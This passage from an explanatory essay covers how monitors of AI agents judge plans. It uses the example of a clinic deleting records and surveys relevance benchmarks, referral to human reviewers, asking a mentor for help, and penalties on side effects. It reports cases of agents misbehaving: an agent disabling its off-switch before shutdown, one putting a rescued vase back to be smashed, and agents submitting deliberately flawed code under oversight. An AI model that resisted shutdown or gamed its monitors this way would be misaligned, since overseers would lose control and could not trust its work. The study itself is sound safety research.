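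They also suggest that a builder should specify which plans the monitor is for. A monitor that judged only deletions by medical organisations would need facts from a few categories, and the problem might become easy, as it does for puzzles with two switches per condition. Plans are open-ended when nobody can state such a restriction for them.

Most of these arguments concern perfect relevance, where a monitor never misses a fact that matters. This is true of the arguments about the number of subsets, the hardness of exact probabilities and the impossibility of completely formalising relevance. Van Rooij's proofs also cover some lower standards, but only ones that a method must meet on every input. None of this rules out a monitor that usually identifies the retention law as relevant. Fodor and Dreyfus, however, doubted that a program could do even this, and language models have made it possible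 to test that.

### What language models do with the facts

Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that a passage about a clinic deleting files makes words about medical records and retention periods more likely to come next. The model doesn't search through a list of facts for the relevant ones, and the computation needed to produce each word doesn't increase with the number of facts in the training data. It therefore avoids the problem faced by R2D1, Dennett's robot that was still labelling irrelevant facts when the bomb went off. But nothing guarantees that the model will make the right association.

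*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the frame problem into a short exercise. The model plays a city guide and reads ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, an apartment building could collapse at any moment, trains are running late, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, and mimosa is in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore. The exercise then adds construction on the way and a closed path near the café. The visitor also now wants to take a train to a museum after the library, so the late trains, which made no difference to the walk to the library, become relevant.

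Oka tested 13 model versions five times each, without worked examples. Oka awarded up to 10 points on each of six criteria, such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the news.

| Model | Average score (of 60) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 | 52–56 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 43–49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40–49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 38–44 |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.0 | 28–28 |
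| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 20–33 |
| Seven other small versions | 0.0 to 19.0 | 0–19 |

Oka concludes cautiously that some models may be acquiring the ability to give meaningful and stable answers to the problem. The gap between the large and small models is too wide to be chance, and all the large models in the table are now old. But the scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own, and no person checked the grades, which Oka lists as a limitation. Phi-3-mini gave the same answer five times, so its five trials amount to one. The exercise has no map or answer key, so nobody can tell whether a route is right or whether the collapsing building is near it.

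Even with a perfect marking scheme, this would test whether the model can sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones. It gets ten facts, which have only 1,024 subsets, and a broad hint that some of them don't matter. Dennett's robots and the clinic's monitor have the harder task of retrieving the right fact when nobody has presented it to them.

Some of the monitor experiments described earlier come closer to this, with less encouraging results. In the *PSG-Agent* tests, GPT-4o did no better when given the users' past conversations. Wu and colleagues' monitor blocked more harmful tools when given the full dialogue, but it also blocked more harmless ones. A monitor can evidently have the relevant fact in its input and fail to use it.

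These studies don't measure how often a monitor takes into account a fact that the text leaves out. A direct test would give the monitor the clinic's plan without mentioning any law, and compare its verdict with its verdict on the same plan for a business that is free to delete anything. The test could then increase the store of documents from ten to ten thousand, with and without one that mentions the nurse's lawsuit. A good monitor would object to the deletion only when that document was included.

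### Knowing what kind of fact to look for

An agent could also narrow the search by working out what sort of problem it has. Jones and colleagues analyse what an agent needs to know when its rules, orders and goals conflict in a way nobody foresaw. They describe five steps in which the agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, compares possible courses of action, and then acts and checks that the conflict has gone. The type might be a contradiction between two rules, a shortage of time or space, an action that satisfies one rule but makes it impossible to satisfy another, or a lack of information.

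The type helps because it points to useful facts. In one of their scenarios, an uncrewed ship has to stop a pirate attack and also inspect an unidentified object adrift in a shipping lane, and it can't do both in time. Because the ship is short of time, it can look for actions that save time. It sends its aerial drone, which normally tracks lifeboats, to mark the object with a beacon, and goes after the pirates itself.

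Knowing the type of conflict can also rule out many facts at once. When the ship faces four simultaneous pirate attacks, four instances of the same duty conflict. A ranking of duties can't settle that, so the agent can ignore everything it knows about which duties come first.

Jones and colleagues identify seven kinds of knowledge that an agent needs. The last three are metaknowledge, or knowledge about which other knowledge to trust and use. The right-hand column applies them to the clinic, assuming the agent knows the retention law and can't cut the bill by 30% without breaking that law.

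| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and frames | What each rule demands, and whether to treat it as a duty or as a cost to weigh | The law is a duty, while the 30% may be open to discussion |
| Expressive preferences | Preferences that depend on the exact situation | An old scan may matter more once its patient has asked for it |
| Action affordances | What an action could achieve outside its usual use | A tool for compressing emails might also compress scans |
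| Dynamic situation model | An up-to-date picture of what is going on | The cheaper provider has just raised its prices |
| Information quality | How reliable a piece of information is | The retention period comes from a lawyer, not an old forum post |
| Mitigation utility | Whether a fact or method would help to choose between plans | How much the staff like the old provider won't settle what to delete |
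| Conflict structure | What type of conflict this is | A legal duty competes with a savings target |

Metaknowledge is the weak point of existing systems. Jones and colleagues compare ten earlier methods, and only one fully provides any of the three kinds: it has a way to judge the quality of information. None fully provides all seven kinds. They also say that the requirements conflict, since an agent that has to act quickly can't carefully evaluate everything it might take into account.

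The analysis rests on a few naval scenarios, and the one with the drone has no simulation results. Jones and colleagues consider the seven kinds of knowledge necessary but don't claim they are sufficient for every conflict. They also assume that the relevant knowledge is available to the agent, and leave the search for it to later work. The process starts only when the agent detects a conflict. If neither the clinic's agent nor its monitor has information about the nurse's lawsuit, neither will detect a conflict in deleting the old staff rotas, so neither has a reason to look for more information.

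## What can a system do when its monitor cannot judge a plan?

When a monitor can't judge a plan, it can send the plan to a person instead of guessing, or the agent can proceed cautiously and ask for help. Both options require the system to detect the uncertainty, which it wouldn't do in the case of the old staff rotas. The clinic can also limit which plans the agent may make, or penalise side effects of every kind. These measures apply to all plans, so they can prevent harm that nobody suspected.

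### When is it worth asking a person?

Some monitors already have a verdict for doubtful cases, such as the request for confirmation in NEXUS. Whether to use it depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a plan has probability $p$ of doing harm, the harm would cost $H$, and a needless referral costs $R$. Approving the plan has an expected cost of $pH$. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, referring the plan costs $R$ when it is fine and nothing extra when it isn't, so the expected cost is $(1-p)R$. Referring is cheaper when

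$$pH > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+H}.$$

If harm costs 1,000 times as much as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

This is a demanding standard. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 plans were unacceptable, a rate of 0.1%. A monitor with no other information would have to refer every plan. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would miss one unacceptable plan among the 9,891 it didn't flag, so it could approve those and refer the other 109.

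But suppose 100 of the 10,000 plans are unacceptable. The same monitor now misses 10 of them, among 9,811 unflagged plans. The risk that an unflagged plan is unacceptable is then 0.102%, just above the threshold, so a person should review the unflagged plans too. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 plans takes about 1,667 hours, or 42 working weeks.

Real reviewers also miss things. If a reviewer catches only a share $c$ of harmful plans, the threshold becomes

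$$p > \frac{R}{R+cH}.$$

For Anthropic's paid testers, $c$ fell from about 0.17 early in a session to about 0.05 after fifty requests, which raises the threshold from 0.6% to 2%. Each referral can therefore make later ones less useful. If the clinic sent all 10,000 plans to tired reviewers who caught 5% of the 10 bad ones, they would stop an average of 0.5 bad plans. If it split the 109 flagged plans among fresh reviewers who caught 17% of the bad ones, they would stop about 1.5.

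Those testers judged single commands. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, so people reviewing plans may well stay alert for longer. The choice of reviewer matters too. For the clinic's deletion, a lawyer would be a better person to ask than the manager, even if the manager were well rested.

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may respond too slowly to check every action. He wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations themselves, ask for help, and do nothing risky until it arrives.

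### Asking before a permanent mistake

Most learning programs try every action and see what works, which is dangerous in settings like surgery, where some mistakes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives an example with two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here unless the agent has some other source of information.

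In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell add a mentor. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance that action $y_t$ avoids a catastrophe at that step, provided none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the steps is then

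$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

The aim is for the agent's chance to approach the mentor's as $T$ grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot in general avoid catastrophe if it asks a mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps. In some cases, the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so the agent can't learn what to do in one region from an answer in another. It has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the risks accumulate. An agent that makes 5,000 mistakes, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, avoids catastrophe with probability $0.999^{5000}$, which is less than 1%.

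Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's behaviour must follow a rule simple enough to learn in settings without catastrophes. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. For a mentor with policy $\pi^m$, this second assumption, called local generalisation, is

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ is a constant. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. If the mentor has already demonstrated that action in a situation close enough to the present one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the distance check keeps each mistake cheap.

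The 2025 paper proves that an agent of this kind can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. It also includes a bound on how often an agent that only tries to avoid catastrophe has to ask. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

After a million steps, this is 10% when $n = 2$, 53% when $n = 10$ and 93% when $n = 100$. These figures leave out constants, and an agent may ask much less often than the bound allows. But the guarantee is about the very long run, while the clinic may change storage providers only once in ten years.

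The agent also needs a perfect measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two as dissimilar. Likewise, unless the measure includes the nurse's lawsuit, deleting last year's batch of old rotas and deleting this year's look almost identical, so the agent would have no reason to ask. And since the agent is judged only against its mentor, an agent whose mentor did not know about the lawsuit could delete the rotas and still count as a success.

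Practical versions have had mixed results. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained simulated robots to avoid states they couldn't recover from and to ask for help if they entered one (*When to Ask for Help*, 2022). Plaut reports tests on a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. Some established novelty detectors did no better at choosing when to ask for help than a random choice at the start of each level. The best methods asked when the agent had low confidence in its next move, or with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed probability works because longer attempts are more likely to trigger a request, and an agent that has gone a long time without finishing is probably doing something wrong.

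Language models were easier to make cautious. In another experiment that Plaut describes, researchers told 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Over 144 tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A language model gave the scores, and the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder about safety. Still, the instruction is easy to add. If an agent quits, the clinic's bill stays the same, which is much less harmful than losing the records.

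### Allowing fewer plans

If a monitor can't find every fact that bears on a plan, the clinic can restrict the agent to plans on which few facts bear. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of plans the agent may make. The facts that matter to at least one of them are

$$\text{Rel}(\mathcal{P}) = \{\, f : V(p, C \cup \{f\}) \neq V(p, C) \text{ for some } p \in \mathcal{P} \,\}.$$

Removing plans from $\mathcal{P}$ never adds a fact to this set and usually removes some. The same is true of facts that matter only in combination. If the agent has no way to delete or alter files, a law against deleting them and a lawsuit that depends on them can hardly change the verdict on anything it does, so the monitor no longer has to take either into account. Removing plans is a rare way to make the problem of relevance easier rather than move it elsewhere.

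The system can limit what the agent is able to do, usually with a list of permitted actions and narrow permissions. Narrow permissions have to specify a lot. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 tasks for agents that can change shared data, and counts any change the user didn't authorise as collateral damage. For each task, somebody had to decide which object the agent may edit, which fields it may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether a related object in another tool is part of the request. A clinic could do this for a weekly backup, but for a one-off request to cut costs, writing the permissions could take longer than doing the job.

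Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* suggests a looser limit, under which the agent prefers plans similar to ones that people have already approved. An agent asked for a burrito would cook one rather than build it with nanotechnology. The page also proposes abortable plans, which the agent can convert at any time into plans with little effect on the world, since switching off the agent isn't enough if machines it built keep running.

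For the clinic, an abortable plan would archive the unread files instead of deleting them. If archive storage costs a tenth as much as ordinary storage, the clinic would still get 90% of the savings from deletion, and it could produce a file if a patient or the nurse's lawyer asked for one. Nobody needs to know about the law or the lawsuit in advance, as long as someone finds out before the archive expires. Some steps have no reversible version, though. If the archive's owner reads the patients' files, the clinic can't undo that breach of privacy.

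Limits also remove good plans, sometimes including the safest one. Suppose the old provider gives a 30% discount to any customer who threatens to leave. Asking for it would cut the bill without touching any files, but an agent that isn't allowed to send emails can't ask. The stricter policy of rejecting whatever the monitor can't verify also removes good plans. And a limit on the agent's deletion tool does little to prevent deletions if the agent can still use the command line.

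### Penalising every large change

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but does unintended damage along the way. The user can be reassured by the success and not look for the damage. One response is to discourage side effects in general, in the hope that nobody has to decide which ones matter.

In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed an early approach, a version of Asimov's first law for planning programs, which still required people to list the conditions to protect. The program could not violate conditions marked "don't disturb", even if it then couldn't reach its goal. If it violated conditions marked "restore", it had to put them right afterwards unless that conflicted with the goal. It could detect potential harm in polynomial time, but only harm to something on the list.

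Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the list with a penalty for closing off possibilities. Let $R(x; y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 (impossible) to 1. If $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, the penalty is

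$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a file can be with the old provider, with the new one, or deleted. The agent can move it in either direction but can't recover it after deletion. For simplicity, let $R$ be 1 for any state the agent can reach and 0 otherwise. Moving the file leaves all three states reachable, so the penalty is 0. Deleting it makes two of the three unreachable, so the penalty is 2/3. This calculation uses no facts about patients or the law.

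A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for any permanent change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases, but sometimes only slightly. With two files there are nine states, and deleting both leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 8/9. In this model, deleting $k$ files has a penalty of $1 - 3^{-k}$. The penalty for deleting five files is 0.996, so it barely discourages the agent from deleting a hundred more.

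Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured lost abilities instead of lost states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most reward it could still earn for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

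$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is now the reward for the task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is an example with invented values and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| | Do nothing | Delete the files | Archive the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary goal: produce any file on request | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Auxiliary goal: have room for new files | 5 | 9 | 8 |
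| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Reward for saving money | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Deleting saves more money, but the penalty makes archiving the better choice. The method penalises gains as well as losses, so the extra room counts against both plans. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent facing shutdown would be penalised for preventing it, which would not happen if only losses counted.

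In small grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent most of the side effects tested. When the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported that a single random goal worked in larger simulated worlds. It also describes avoiding side effects as a version of the frame problem.

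### Where relevance comes back

With these penalties, the designer doesn't have to decide which side effects matter, but still has to choose which goals and variables to include. If the table included only the goal of having room for new files, deleting would score 0.60 and archiving 0.50, so the agent would delete the records. Similarly, if the model tracks only how much space is free, it has no state in which a file is missing, so deletion closes off no options in the model.

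*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own ability to pursue other goals, not other people's. If the clinic's agent encrypted every file and kept the only key, it could still open the files, but the doctors could not.

The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the agent is penalized for any difference from the world's starting state, it is penalized even for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which such an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent has an incentive to undo its own work. One such agent was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the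 agent had not acted.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives but can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that disables its off-switch two steps before shutdown. If it had done nothing, it could still have disabled the switch one step later, so the comparison gives a penalty of 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250 under their settings. Simulating several steps ahead fixes this if the simulation reaches far enough, which would mean two years for a setting that deletes files after two years.

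Arbital lists other ways to keep measured impact low, such as freezing everything in place or altering people's brains so they don't notice the change. A commenter on the same page would rather have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections. That may give the agent a better idea of which effects matter, but it again depends on reviewers.

### Penalties for language-model agents

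All these experiments used small simulated worlds in which a program could calculate or learn what the agent was still able to do. Nobody can calculate that for an agent with a command line. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the calculation with scores from weaker language models. Each overseer $q_i$ scores every proposed action $a$ and a cautious baseline action $a_0$. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

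$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|,$$

where $U$ is the stronger agent's own rating of the action.

The strength of the penalty changes with experience. After each step, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 if something did, and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the violation rate the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ controls how fast $\lambda$ adjusts. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a full violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the two balance at one violation in ten steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate won't exceed $\alpha$, whatever situations come up, if the baseline action is always safe and the overseers always score other actions differently from it.

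One test of the method used text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and hurt people. In one game, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% without a penalty and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, it committed them at a rate of 10.9% and earned 49.0. The rewards varied by 7 or 8 points, so the drop in reward may be due to chance. In a second experiment, on coding, weaker overseers also kept the rate of deliberately flawed work close to the target, but the agent solved far fewer problems than it did without them.

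This is encouraging for frequent, minor harms, but the method suits the clinic's problem badly because it learns from violations. Each step without a violation lowers the penalty slightly, and only a violation raises it again. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and destroying the patient records even once would be catastrophic for the clinic. The system also has to observe the loss to learn from it, and the clinic might not discover a missing record for years.

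The overseers in the games specialised in harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, so people had again chosen in advance what to measure. The games also had no option to do nothing. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and a language model had to identify those violations before the penalty could work.
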